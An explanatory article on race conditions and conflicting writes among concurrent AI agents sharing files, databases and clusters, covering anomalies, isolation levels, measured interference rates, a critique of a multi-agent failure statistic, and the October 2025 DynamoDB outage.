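# Race Conditions and Conflicting Writes Among AI Agents That Share a System

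## What a race condition is and why agents are prone to it

A race condition is a fault in which the result of a computation depends on the order in which concurrent steps take effect, and some of those orders give a wrong result. The term was in use by 1954, when it appeared in David Huffman's doctoral thesis on switching circuits. In a circuit, the fault can occur because two signals travelling by different paths may reach a gate in either order. Programmers met the same fault once two programs could change the same record, and database designers have been developing remedies since the 1970s.

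Race conditions now occur among AI agents that work at the same time on the same files, databases or live systems. Even if each agent does its own task correctly, the shared system can end up in a state that nobody intended. The old remedies were mostly designed for operations that last milliseconds. An agent's operation may include minutes of expensive reasoning, so it is not obvious which remedies still work.

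### Agents, tools and shared state

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Code outside the model carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This round trip is called a tool call, and it is the only way an agent can observe or change anything outside itself. The model's context is the text it receives as input each time, including its instructions, its earlier output and all the tool results so far.

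Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that builders of multi-agent systems neglect concurrency, define shared state by who can change it. Files, database rows and objects in a game world are shared because any agent with access can change them. An agent's mailbox is also shared, because other agents put messages into it. An agent's context is not, because only that agent can directly change it. A read is an action that leaves shared state unchanged, and a write is one that changes it. Reasoning is neither, because it takes time but changes nothing outside the agent.

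*Transactions*, in the PostgreSQL manual, describes a transaction as several steps bundled into a single all-or-nothing operation, with the stages in between hidden from other transactions. If Alice pays Bob, the database lowers her balance and raises his, or it does neither. An agent's task often looks like a transaction from outside (look up the balance, work out what the customer is owed, record it), but it is one only if somebody has built the system to run those steps as a single operation.

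### An account that holds 100

Suppose agent A must credit a refund of 50 to an account holding 100, and agent B must deduct a fee of 20. If one finishes before the other starts, the account ends at 130 whichever goes first. But each agent reads the balance in one tool call, does some reasoning, and then stores a new balance in a second call.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
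| 0 s | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 s | works out 100 + 50 | reads 100 | 100 |
| 9 s | writes 150 | works out 100 − 20 | 150 |
| 14 s | | writes 80 | 80 |

The refund is missing from the final balance. If B had written first, the account would have ended at 150 and the fee would be missing instead. Both agents calculated correctly from a balance that was accurate when they read it, and both can honestly report success.

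If two agents each read a value and then write a new one, their four operations can interleave in six ways. In two of these, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the result is 130. Of the other four, two give 80 and two give 150. Database designers call a run serializable if it ends as though the participants had gone one at a time. Four of the six possible runs fail that test, but timing keeps such failures rare in ordinary software.

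*S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents that share text, gives a structural definition of a race. Two agents read the same version of an object, each prepares a change, and both commit against that version without reading again after the first commit. Earlier drafts of the paper defined the race by its outcome, as a final state outside every valid path to the goal, but reviewers objected that there was no agreed way to define a valid path when the state is natural language. The structural definition is much easier to check, but it also includes harmless overlaps. For example, two agents that both read a support ticket as open and both mark it closed fit the definition, even though the ticket ends up in the correct state.

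### The gap between reading and writing

MITRE's *CWE-362*, the entry on race conditions in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that programmers may assume some code runs too quickly for anything to interfere. Its example is the statement `x++`, which adds one to a variable. It looks like a single step, but the machine reads the old value, computes the new one and writes it back. Interference is possible but rarely causes trouble, so such faults survive testing. MITRE warns that black-box tests, which examine a program only from outside, would not detect faults that can occur only within a very short interval, and it advises testers to insert artificial delays between the relevant statements to expose them.

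An agent's reasoning builds in a delay, which Yang and colleagues put at seconds to minutes, against milliseconds for a simple tool call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds and the tools 0.1 seconds. On average, however, the tools took longer than the model, at 16.8 seconds against 11.5, because a few tool calls ran very long. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on them.

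Other studies disagree about how much of an agent's running time the model takes. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code on five benchmarks and found that tools took up to 28.7% of the time on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, while the model took most of the rest. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that components other than the language model dominated the running time in half of the applications it examined. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that reasoning took 40–45% of task time. It also found that running tests was the largest use of the command line with both models it tested.

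This disagreement hardly matters for races. The relevant time is between a read and the write that depends on it, and a ten-minute test suite makes the read just as out of date as ten minutes of thought. "Slow thinking, fast tools" is therefore too simple a picture, but accounting for slow tools makes the gap between read and write longer.

The gap between reading and writing is also longer than one step. Yuan and colleagues observed that agents mostly read and explore early in a task and mostly execute and write late in it, so the gap can approach the length of the whole task. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a user request took a median of 38 seconds and an average of 4.3 minutes. The agent's context carries over to the next request, so the information in it keeps getting older while the user pauses before typing again. The median pause was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten lasted more than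 20 minutes.

Suppose, as a rough model, that other agents change a record at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of *T* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*T*/10). This is about 1 in 60,000 for a program with a gap of 10 milliseconds, 6% for a gap of 38 seconds, and 35% for a gap of 4.3 minutes. Only the length of the gap differs between these cases. Real agents do not write at random moments, and those working on parts of one job probably collide more often than this.

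### What the agent has read stays read

A long gap between reading and writing is more damaging because, by default, an agent does not notice changes made in the meantime. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's context as append-only. New results go at the end and earlier text stays unchanged, partly because an unchanged beginning lets the servers reuse earlier computation. If an agent reads *x* as v0 and another agent then changes it to v1, the first agent will keep treating v0 as the value until it reads *x* again or the surrounding software tells it about the change. A local variable in a program behaves in the same way, but it usually lasts only for one short function.

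When an agent's context nears the model's limit, the software may replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction, or clear old tool results. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions. Neither operation checks the current state of the shared system. A summary can repeat an outdated value, and clearing a tool result may remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the context.

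*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge when to check a tool result again. Each of its 1,864 conversations ended in a question that the model could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again, and human annotators judged which was preferable after a short, a medium and a long delay. Without timestamps, the models matched the clear human judgements about as well as random guessing would. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing scores 50%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models little, though further training on such cases looked promising. The scores may well be out of date, since the models were from 2025, and the test concerned elapsed time rather than changes made by other agents. The underlying difficulty is structural, because an old value looks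 exactly like a new one when nothing in the context is dated.

Agents also read a great deal. According to Lyu and colleagues, they search entire code repositories and list everything in a cluster before choosing an action. An agent's read set, meaning everything it has read that its next write may depend on, cannot be listed in advance because the agent decides what to read as it works. In Anthropic's description of its own practice, an agent holds references such as file paths and stored queries, loads what they point to when needed, and uses each finding to decide what to look at next.

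A database query specifies what it will read and write, but the reads and writes of a general program are harder to separate. In the logs of both Claude Code and Codex, the tool that agents call most often runs arbitrary commands. Even a call that names its target may affect more than that target. On Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, a command that changes one object can trigger a chain of automatic changes to others.

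The odds worked out above rise with the number of records an agent relies on. If it relies on twenty records instead of one, each changing independently every ten minutes, a gap of 38 seconds gives a 72% chance that at least one of them has changed. Most such changes will not matter to what the agent is about to do, so a remedy that reacts to every change will usually react unnecessarily.

### Writes that replace and writes that build

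In the timeline, each agent calculated the new balance and stored the result, but the database could have done the arithmetic. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes two transactions that each update the same balance with an instruction like `balance = balance + 100`. The second waits for the first to finish and then starts from the updated row. If A had sent "add 50" and B had sent "subtract 20", the account would have ended at 130 in either order, and neither agent would have needed to read the balance.

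A replacing write, such as "set the balance to 150", leaves the same value whatever was there before. Overwriting a configuration setting and deleting an entry are also replacing writes. The effect of a building write, such as "add 50", depends on what is already there. Other building writes include appending to a list and creating an entry to which the server assigns a number. Lyu and colleagues call the two kinds blind writes and read-modify-writes, and suggest telling them apart by what happens when the write is repeated. Repeating a replacing write is harmless, while repeating a request to create an entry leaves two entries.

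Building writes have drawbacks too. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a response can time out after the write has taken effect. An agent that sees the timeout may well retry. Repeating "set the balance to 150" changes nothing if nobody else has written in the meantime, but repeating "add 50" credits the refund twice and leaves the account at 180. Building writes can also be harder to fix when they arrive out of order. With two replacing writes, the system only has to keep the value that should have come last. With building writes, each result depends on the one before, so the system may have to undo several and reapply them in the right order. This isn't necessary for additions, which give the same total in any order, but it matters when agents add paragraphs to a document.

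The fix also works only when the tool can do the computation, and much of what people want from an agent is computation that no tool can do. To revise a paragraph, or to decide whether a customer deserves the refund in the first place, the agent must read first and then reason. If it then saves the whole document, it replaces the current version with one based on an old reading, which is how the refund was lost.

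### Which systems are at risk

According to Lyu and colleagues, two tool calls conflict when one writes something that the other reads or writes. Any number of agents may read the same thing if none of them changes it. Ten agents cannot race if each summarises a different report into its own file. Yang and colleagues likewise place systems with disjoint inputs at lower risk, and suggest that planning or the quality of the reasoning may limit their performance instead.

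Code repositories and business records also easily meet this condition, whenever two agents work on related items, as does a shared memory, a common store of notes that every agent reads and adds to. Writes to live infrastructure have more serious consequences. Zheng and colleagues list restarting jobs, promoting data snapshots, deleting artifacts and changing access rights among the things agents now do.

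Giving each agent its own files to write does not prevent every race condition, because one agent can still read a file that another is about to change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads a utility file and writes a new module that calls its function `f_A`, while another agent renames that function to `func_A`. The agents write to different files, but the program no longer runs because the new module calls the function by its old name.

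Agents can also conflict over something other than an existing file, such as the next number in a sequence. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, the software engineer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes running two instances of Claude Code in separate working copies of one project. Each needed to write a migration, a numbered script that changes the structure of a database, and each created number 267. The two scripts had different contents but the same filename, and the second silently overwrote the first.

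## How correct actions combine into a wrong result

The lost refund was easy to recognise as a fault because only one final balance was right. Most work given to agents has no single right result. After two agents have spent ten minutes changing the same code repository, nobody has a list of acceptable final states to check the result against. Serializability avoids the need for such a list. Database designers assume that each participant works correctly when it runs alone, so they accept any result that the participants could have produced by taking turns in some order.

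Lyu and colleagues split this requirement into two parts for agents. Each read must return what the agent would have found at its place in the queue, and each object must end in the state it would have been in after the whole queue had run.

### The dependency graph

Ten agents can queue in more than 3.6 million orders, so trying them all is hopeless. Rerunning the agents would prove little anyway, since a language model may act differently the second time. The usual test needs only a record of what each agent read and wrote. It treats each agent's whole task as one transaction and draws a node for it. An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any equivalent queue. Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of such guarantees, uses three kinds of arrow:

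- A write-read arrow runs from A to B if B read a value that A wrote.
- A write-write arrow runs from A to B if B replaced a value that A wrote.
- A read-write arrow runs from A to B if A read a value that B then replaced. A worked from the old value, so its turn must come before B's.

A search also depends on items it did not return. Jepsen, a project that tests databases for faults of this kind, gives the example of a student who looks at every library book about kiwis just after a professor has checked one out. The student's search depends on the professor's loan, even though she never touches the missing book.

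If the arrows form no cycle, the agents can be sorted so that every arrow points forward, and the sorted list is the queue. If there is a cycle, some agent had to go both before and after another, which no queue allows. The account example has a cycle. B overwrote A's balance, which gives an arrow from A to B, but B had read the balance that A replaced, which gives an arrow from B to A.

The test is slightly too strict if one cares only about what agents read and what is left at the end. Suppose agent 1 reads a setting, agent 2 replaces it, agent 1 replaces it again, and agent 3 replaces it once more without reading it. Agents 1 and 2 form a cycle, yet the value agent 1 read and the final value are the same as if the agents had run one at a time in the order 1, 2, 3. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) removes the discrepancy by defining serializability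 through the graph itself, and according to Adya every realistic database system enforces the graph version. A gap in the record is a more serious problem, because an unlogged read leaves an arrow out of the graph and a bad run may pass.

### The common anomalies

Some failures are common enough to have names. Berenson and colleagues write r1[x] when transaction 1 reads item x, and w2[x] when transaction 2 writes it. A transaction commits when its writes become final and aborts when the system discards them.

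In a lost update, one agent reads an item, a second agent writes to it, and the first then writes over the second's change (r1[x] w2[x] w1[x]). In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent speeds up a function in a file while another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. Both start from the same version and save the whole file, so whichever saves last erases the other's work. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test.

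In a dirty read, transaction 2 reads a value that transaction 1 wrote (w1[x] r2[x]), and transaction 1 then aborts. Similarly, a worker agent can start on a supervisor's plan before the supervisor withdraws it. In Khan's tests on three model families, supervisors withdrew plans in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions. Unless the software tracked which work depended on the plan, all 120 sessions with a withdrawal ended in a corrupted state. Adya also covers reads that happen before the writer has finished. Agents are especially exposed to this because most of their tool calls take effect at once. If an agent is renaming a function across twelve files, anyone who reads the code after the sixth file has changed sees a broken program.

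Read skew occurs when an agent reads one item, another transaction changes that item and a related one, and the agent then reads the related item. Berenson and colleagues describe two accounts holding 50 each, with 40 transferred from the first to the second. An agent that reads the first account before the transfer and the second account afterwards will report a total of 140, although the actual total was 100 both before and after the transfer.

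A phantom is an item that matches a search but is added after the search has run. "A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels" gives the example of a set of tasks that may not exceed eight hours in total and currently adds up to seven. If two scheduling agents each search the list, find seven hours and add a one-hour task, the total becomes nine. Each agent added a task that would have matched the other's search, without changing anything the other had read.

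Write skew is similar, but the items already exist. Suppose two agents maintain a pair of servers, at least one of which must stay up. Each agent checks that both are running, then shuts down a different one for repairs. Each followed the rule based on what it had read, but together they took down both servers. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the general pattern as r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y]. Each agent read the item that the other then changed, so a read-write arrow runs in each direction between them.

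These names do not cover every failure. *Systematic definition and classification of data anomalies in DBMS (English Version)* (2021) lists at least 17 kinds. The cycle test also detects failures that have no name.

### Stale reads and the missing arrow

The stale read is probably the failure people most associate with concurrent agents, and it is the hardest to classify. Khan describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent, acting for the user, changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th.

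Khan counts this as a separate anomaly. Yet the graph has only one arrow, from the agent that booked the flight to the agent that changed the date, so the run is serializable, meaning that it ended as if the booking had finished before the date change began. A queue would not have protected the traveller, because in that order the flight would still be on the wrong day.

A queue does protect the traveller if the agent that changes the date also looks for existing bookings and moves them. Without a queue, that agent might look after the flight agent has read the old date but before it has booked the flight. It then finds no bookings to move, and the booking that appears a moment later is a phantom. The missed booking adds an arrow in the opposite direction, which completes the cycle. The flight is on the wrong day, although it would have been on the right day if the agents had taken turns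 in either order.

So a stale read is half of a cycle, and whether the other half exists depends on what the other agent was supposed to check. The same is true of the example where one agent renamed a function while another was writing a call to it. If the first agent searched for callers before the other agent's new module existed, the interleaving caused the failure. If it never searched, the program could have broken even if the agents had taken turns, and the remedy is a better procedure for renaming functions.

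### The canary deployment

Lyu and colleagues measured a complete cycle of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster. A Kubernetes deployment describes a service to run, including its image, the packaged software. A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Its task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research collection of incidents for testing agents that operate computer systems.

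Agent B had to prepare a canary release for `geo`, in which a separate copy of the service takes a small share of live traffic so that engineers can watch it before relying on it. B's instructions were to read `geo`'s current image and create a deployment called `geo-canary` with the same image, which would have no running copies until the next release window.

| Time | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
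| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | Three deployments have the bad image |
| before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A plans to repair those three |
| 4.5 s | B reads `geo`'s image | B has the name of the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates `geo-canary` | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs its three deployments | Only the canary is still bad |

Both agents reported success. No alarm went off, because the deployment had no running copies that could fail. The bad image would have started receiving traffic at the next release.

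Two read-write arrows connect the agents:

```
A ──── A listed the deployments, then B added one ────▶ B
B ──── B read geo's image, then A replaced it ────────▶ A
```

A's list has no canary in it, so A's turn must come before B's, but B found the bad image on `geo`, so B's turn must also come before A's. Neither order produces the cluster's final state, because in both the canary ends with the correct image. If A goes first, it repairs `geo`, and B then copies the correct image into the canary. If B goes first, it copies the bad image, but A's search then finds four faulty deployments instead of three and repairs them all.

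A stronger model might have acted differently, although Lyu and colleagues argue that none would have, since every step was correct at the moment it ran. Agent A's closing check listed the canary, but A decided it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the image. Even then, a closing check helps only if it happens to run after the other agent's write, and A could not rule out another deployment appearing a second later.

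As with the renamed function, forbidding the two agents to write the same object would not have helped. Claude Code, for example, instructs the members of its agent teams to work on separate sets of files. A and B already met that condition. A changed three existing deployments and B created a new one, so there was no write-write arrow. To prevent the failure, an ownership rule would also have to cover reads. It would have to stop anyone from changing `geo`'s image while B was relying on it, or adding any deployment while A was relying on its list.

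In a similar example from *S-Bus*, two agents read a shared database schema, and a third agent then switches it from PostgreSQL to SQLite. One of the readers writes a migration script and the other writes tests, both still for PostgreSQL, and no error appears. Like the flight booking, this run has stale reads but no cycle, so it is less clearly a concurrency fault than the canary.

### Isolation levels

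A database can enforce serializability, but only by making some transactions wait or start again. To reduce these delays, databases also offer weaker isolation levels, which permit some anomalies.

Under read committed isolation, a transaction reads only data that other transactions have committed. Two reads a moment apart may still return data from different states of the database.

Under snapshot isolation, all of a transaction's reads come from the committed data as it stood when the transaction started, apart from its own changes. When the transaction is ready to commit, the system checks whether any other transaction has committed a change to the same items since that start. If one has, the later transaction aborts. Berenson and colleagues call this rule first-committer-wins. They give these possibilities for the anomalies above:

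| Anomaly | Read committed | Snapshot isolation | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty read | prevented | prevented | prevented |
| Lost update | possible | prevented | prevented |
| Read skew | possible | prevented | prevented |
| Phantom | possible | sometimes possible | prevented |
| Write skew | possible | possible | prevented |

The entry is "sometimes possible" because a snapshot prevents phantoms only in the sense that a transaction repeating a search in its own snapshot always gets the same result. The two scheduling agents can still each add an hour, because they create different items, which don't conflict under first-committer-wins.

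First-committer-wins compares writes only with other writes, so under snapshot isolation the agents that shut down different servers would both commit, as would both agents in the canary trace. Khan likewise concludes that agents in general need both a consistent snapshot to reason from and a system that makes sure what they read has not changed by the time they write.

Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, a study of contradictory facts in agents' long-term memory, tested the isolation levels on PostgreSQL 17.10. The experiments forced transactions to overlap in the harmful way, with 30 runs for each combination. Read committed allowed the lost update, read skew, phantom and write skew in every run. Snapshot isolation allowed the phantom and write skew in every run, and the serializable level allowed none of the four. Because the experiments forced the overlaps, these rates confirm what each level permits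 but don't measure how often such overlaps happen in practice.

Wang's lost-update test also measured abort rates and throughput. When *w* transactions tried to update the same item, both stricter levels aborted (*w* − 1)/*w* of them, which is half for two writers and 94% for sixteen. With sixteen writers, read committed completed 44.8 commits a second, against about 3.1 at the stricter levels. But if only one update in each round of sixteen survives the overwriting, read committed preserves 44.8 / 16 = 2.8 updates a second, which is no more than the stricter levels, and it reports the lost updates as successful.

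Running agents at "repeatable read" can give different guarantees on different databases. PostgreSQL uses that name for snapshot isolation. In Berenson and colleagues' scheme, it refers to a lock-based level that prevents write skew but permits phantoms, so that level is neither stronger nor weaker than snapshot isolation.

Adya objected to earlier definitions of the isolation levels. Berenson and colleagues forbid certain patterns while a transaction is still running, such as another transaction overwriting a value that it has read. They acknowledge that these rules are a disguised description of locking. The rules exclude some harmless runs, as well as systems that let transactions proceed freely and check them at the end. Adya instead defined each level by the cycles it forbids among committed transactions. Read committed forbids cycles of only write-write and write-read arrows, along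 with reads of aborted or unfinished work. Serializability also forbids cycles that include read-write arrows. Adya's definitions suit agents better because they let a system either make an agent wait or let it work and check afterwards.

Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the isolation level by application. Agents that change a shared codebase may need serializability, while agents in a debate, each working on its own arguments, may manage with read committed. In 1995, Berenson and colleagues doubted that snapshot isolation, a seemingly sensible compromise, suits long transactions that compete with many short ones for the same data. A long transaction is unlikely to be the first to commit a change to everything it writes, so it will probably abort. An agent's task is very long compared with the transactions of that time, so the same problem may affect agents.

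An isolation level protects only what happens inside one transaction, and a database normally treats an agent's separate tool calls as separate transactions. The refund still disappears even though each transaction is serializable. Switching the database to its strictest isolation level does not prevent this unless some software also ties the agent's reads to the write that depends on them.

### Conflicts that serializability does not cover

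Serializability guarantees only that the result is one the agents could have produced by running one at a time in some order, and some orders produce bad results. If one user tells an agent to upgrade a library to version 5 and another tells a second agent to keep it at version 4, whichever agent goes last will undo the other's work. Lyu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee by requiring that every serial order leave each agent a state from which it can do its task. They treat any failure of this condition as a fault in the specification. This is reasonable for a theory, but the users in this example would hardly care whether the fault was in the specification or in the concurrency control.

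Serializability also does not determine which order is right. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, and one agent sets *x* to half of *y* while another sets *y* to half of *x*. If the agents take turns, the result is either *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, or *x* = 2 and *y* = 4. A serializable system may produce either pair, but not 4 for both. The order also need not match real time. A serializable database may give an agent a value that another agent replaced before the first one began, as long as running the transactions one at a time in some order would produce the same results. Jepsen's guide describes a stronger guarantee, strong serializability, which also requires a transaction that finished before another started to come first in the order. Even this guarantee would allow the wrong flight booking, because the agent's work overlapped with the change of date.

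Paragraphs in a shared text can also contradict each other even when all the writes happen in the correct order. *S-Bus* tested this by having four agents running GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, edit the same text. The 180 trials covered investment portfolios, patient records and the design of a programming interface. In half of the trials, the system rejected any write based on an old version and had the agent try again. A language model judged the final texts and found contradictions in all 90 written with these version checks and in 77 of the 90 written without them.

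As designed, the checks kept more of the agents' contributions. About 53% of attempted writes went through, compared with 25% without checks. But the contributions were inconsistent. One agent would set the share of equities in a portfolio at 65%, the next would set it at 60%, and both figures stayed in the text. Without the checks, agents overwrote one another's work, which removed some of the contradictions.

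This is weak evidence that version checks make texts worse. The texts were poor under both conditions, and nobody had compared the judge's verdicts on this question with those of human readers. In a companion test, each agent wrote a separate part, and the judge found all 600 results coherent, with or without checks. Stale reads may have done no harm there, or the judge may have been unable to detect it. The experiments do show that a system can preserve every write and still produce a text that no reader could act on.

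A harmless change can also complete a cycle. If one agent adds a line to a log file that another agent has read, the addition creates a read-write arrow like any other. Whether the change matters depends on what the second agent used the file for, which a record of reads and writes does not show.

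## How often agents overwrite or mislead one another

Measured rates of interference between concurrent agents range from zero to 100%, mostly because tests divide the work differently. Overwriting is almost certain when every agent writes to the same place at the same moment, and impossible when no agent touches anything another one uses.

### Four agents sharing a store

In one small test in *S-Bus*, four agents wrote at the same time to a single key, a named entry in a shared store that kept only the last write to arrive. All 20 trials ended in silent overwrites. The paper reports this result in one sentence, and the section it cites for details describes a different test, in which four agents worked on a bug in the web framework Django. Each agent had its own key, and together they made 60 write attempts without a conflict.

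A larger test in the same paper makes the 20 out of 20 result look unsurprising. In each of 480 trials without version checks, four agents each tried to add ten contributions to one key, and exactly 10 of the 40 contributions survived. According to the paper, the test's rules guarantee this number because four agents write in each round and only one write lasts. The test confirms that the software meets its specification, but it cannot show how often agents would collide when the test doesn't force them to.

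The paper's figure for stale reads is more informative. Four agents running GPT-4o mini planned a data pipeline together, one each for ingestion, transformation, storage and monitoring. Each agent read the whole plan but wrote only its own part. At every write, a counter in the server recorded whether anything the agent had read had since changed. In the 40 trials without enforced checks, this was true of 590 of 639 writes (92%).

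The rate stayed between 90% and 94% across eight subjects, from healthcare to gaming. The paper attributes this to the test's layout, in which four agents wrote concurrently to parts that all of them read. Nobody checked whether the outdated readings made the plans worse. Many probably did no harm, since a storage design can still work after the monitoring plan is reworded. The 92% therefore measures exposure to outdated content, and the damage could be far smaller.

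### Agents in one code repository

Coding agents often share a checkout, a single working copy of a project under the version control system Git. `git add` places a file in a waiting area called the index, and `git commit` records everything in the index. Two agents in one checkout share one index, so if agent A adds a file and agent B adds another before A commits, A's commit includes both files.

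Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, measured how often this happens with two scripted writers. In each round, the writers started at the same instant and each made 20 commits, adding one new file per commit. They retried whenever Git's index lock blocked them.

| | No pause, 10 rounds | 200 ms pause, 10 rounds | No pause, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits attempted | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
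| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other writer's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Commits under the other writer's message | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Files missing from every commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A 200-millisecond pause between `git add` and `git commit` raised the share of mixed-up commits from 5% to 100%. Git's lock did not help because it protects the index only while each command runs, not between the two. All of these faults disappeared when each writer had a separate working copy with its own index.

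Almost all the files still reached the repository, so a build would usually pass. But the commit history is damaged, so anyone who later undoes A's commit will also remove B's file.

Mikhalev used scripts because a race like this shows up over thousands of attempts, not in a dozen agent sessions. A real agent that adds a file in one tool call and commits it in the next leaves a gap of several seconds, far longer than 200 milliseconds, which makes a collision more likely. But it also commits much less often, which makes one less likely. If a second agent commits once every ten minutes and leaves five seconds between the two commands, its file is in the index for 5 of every 600 seconds, so roughly 0.8% of the first agent's commits would pick it up. An agent that runs both commands in a single call leaves almost no gap.

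Mikhalev's writers only created new files, so the test does not cover updates lost when two agents edit the same file. These losses are easy to miss because the program usually still compiles without the missing change.

### The 36.9% figure

Yang and colleagues claim that many failures attributed to poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures. Part of their evidence is a table that lists failure rates and assigns a concurrency cause to each. Some of the rates come from Silo-Bench, a test of agents that each hold part of the information. Another comes from an earlier audit, which classed 36.9% of failures as "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to stale reads and inconsistent state, but they did not re-examine the runs behind the figure.

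The audit is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who collected records of multi-agent runs on benchmark tasks, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Human annotators read over 150 of them and worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure, which they revised until independent annotators largely agreed. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so 36.9% does not mean that misalignment spoiled 36.9% of runs. The class has six parts:

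| Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.98% |
| An agent fails to ask for clarification | 11.65% |
| The work drifts away from the task | 7.15% |
| The conversation starts over unexpectedly | 2.33% |
| An agent withholds information | 1.66% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 0.17% |

The largest part of this class is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, a failure that would occur even if the agent were alone. Failing to ask for clarification does not require concurrency either. In a later version of the audit, with 1,642 runs, the class falls to 32.3% of failures, and this mismatch is still its largest part, at 13.2%.

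Some of the smaller failure categories could include races. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which agent A broadcasts a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Someone reading the record might well conclude that C had ignored B's input. But ignored input accounts for only 0.17% of all failures, and adding withheld information brings the share to only 1.8%.

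The systems in the audit also had few opportunities for races. MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line of roles, and ChatDev moves through the phases of a software project. In AppWorld and Magentic-One, a central agent directs the others. Of the seven systems, Cemri and colleagues describe only HyperAgent, a software engineering system, as running agents in parallel. Agents that take turns can still act on stale reads. One might read a file on its first turn and rely on that reading on its third, after another agent has changed the file. But the program fixes the order of the turns, so this failure does not depend on timing.

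So the 36.9% figure does not support the claim that Yang and colleagues base on it. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the 14 kinds of failure don't include lost updates or stale reads, and annotators had to classify any race they found as something else. The audited systems also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. If newer models make fewer mistakes on their own, races may account for a larger share of the remaining failures, particularly as more systems run agents in parallel.

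Other papers describe the same audit differently. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents model one another, treats the misalignment class as a failure to track other agents' roles, knowledge and intentions. That also doesn't easily explain the largest part of the class, which can occur with a single agent. *S-Bus* credits Cemri and colleagues with finding that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in production runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. But the audit's seven systems don't include LangGraph, and its runs came from benchmarks rather than production.

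Cemri and colleagues blame the way people organise these systems. Changing the role descriptions and structure of some systems improved results, including a 15.6% gain for ChatDev, but they concluded that such fixes were not enough. Experiments that change one thing and measure the result can reveal more about causes than relabelling old failures. Yang and colleagues cite a few examples, including CodeR, a system for fixing software bugs, which resolved 22% of its tasks with a graph that put dependent pieces of work in order and 10% without it. The cause is still uncertain, because removing the graph may also have removed useful planning.

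Their claim is also narrower than it appears in the table, since it covers only systems in which agents read or change shared state during long periods of reasoning. The canary deployment showed that the mechanism is real within that scope, but we still lack a measurement of how many failures it causes.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The best-documented recent example of two automated processes interfering with each other in production did not involve AI, as far as the public account shows. On the night of 19–20 October 2025, applications could not connect to DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the Northern Virginia region. AWS explained the cause in its post-event summary.

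DynamoDB's servers sit behind a large and changing set of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests. Applications find them through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan assigning load balancers to each name. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that the service could keep running if one copy failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the one already in force. It then updated the names one by one.

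Two of the Enactors interfered in the following order:

1. The first Enactor checked its plan, started to apply it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it to every name.
4. The second Enactor then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and put its old plan in place of the new one. Its check had passed long before and was now out of date.
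6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then the plan in use, and every address under the regional name disappeared.

Connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the DNS records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them manually. They restored the records by 2:25 a.m., and connections recovered over the next 15 minutes as old records expired. Other AWS services that depended on DynamoDB took longer to recover, and customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

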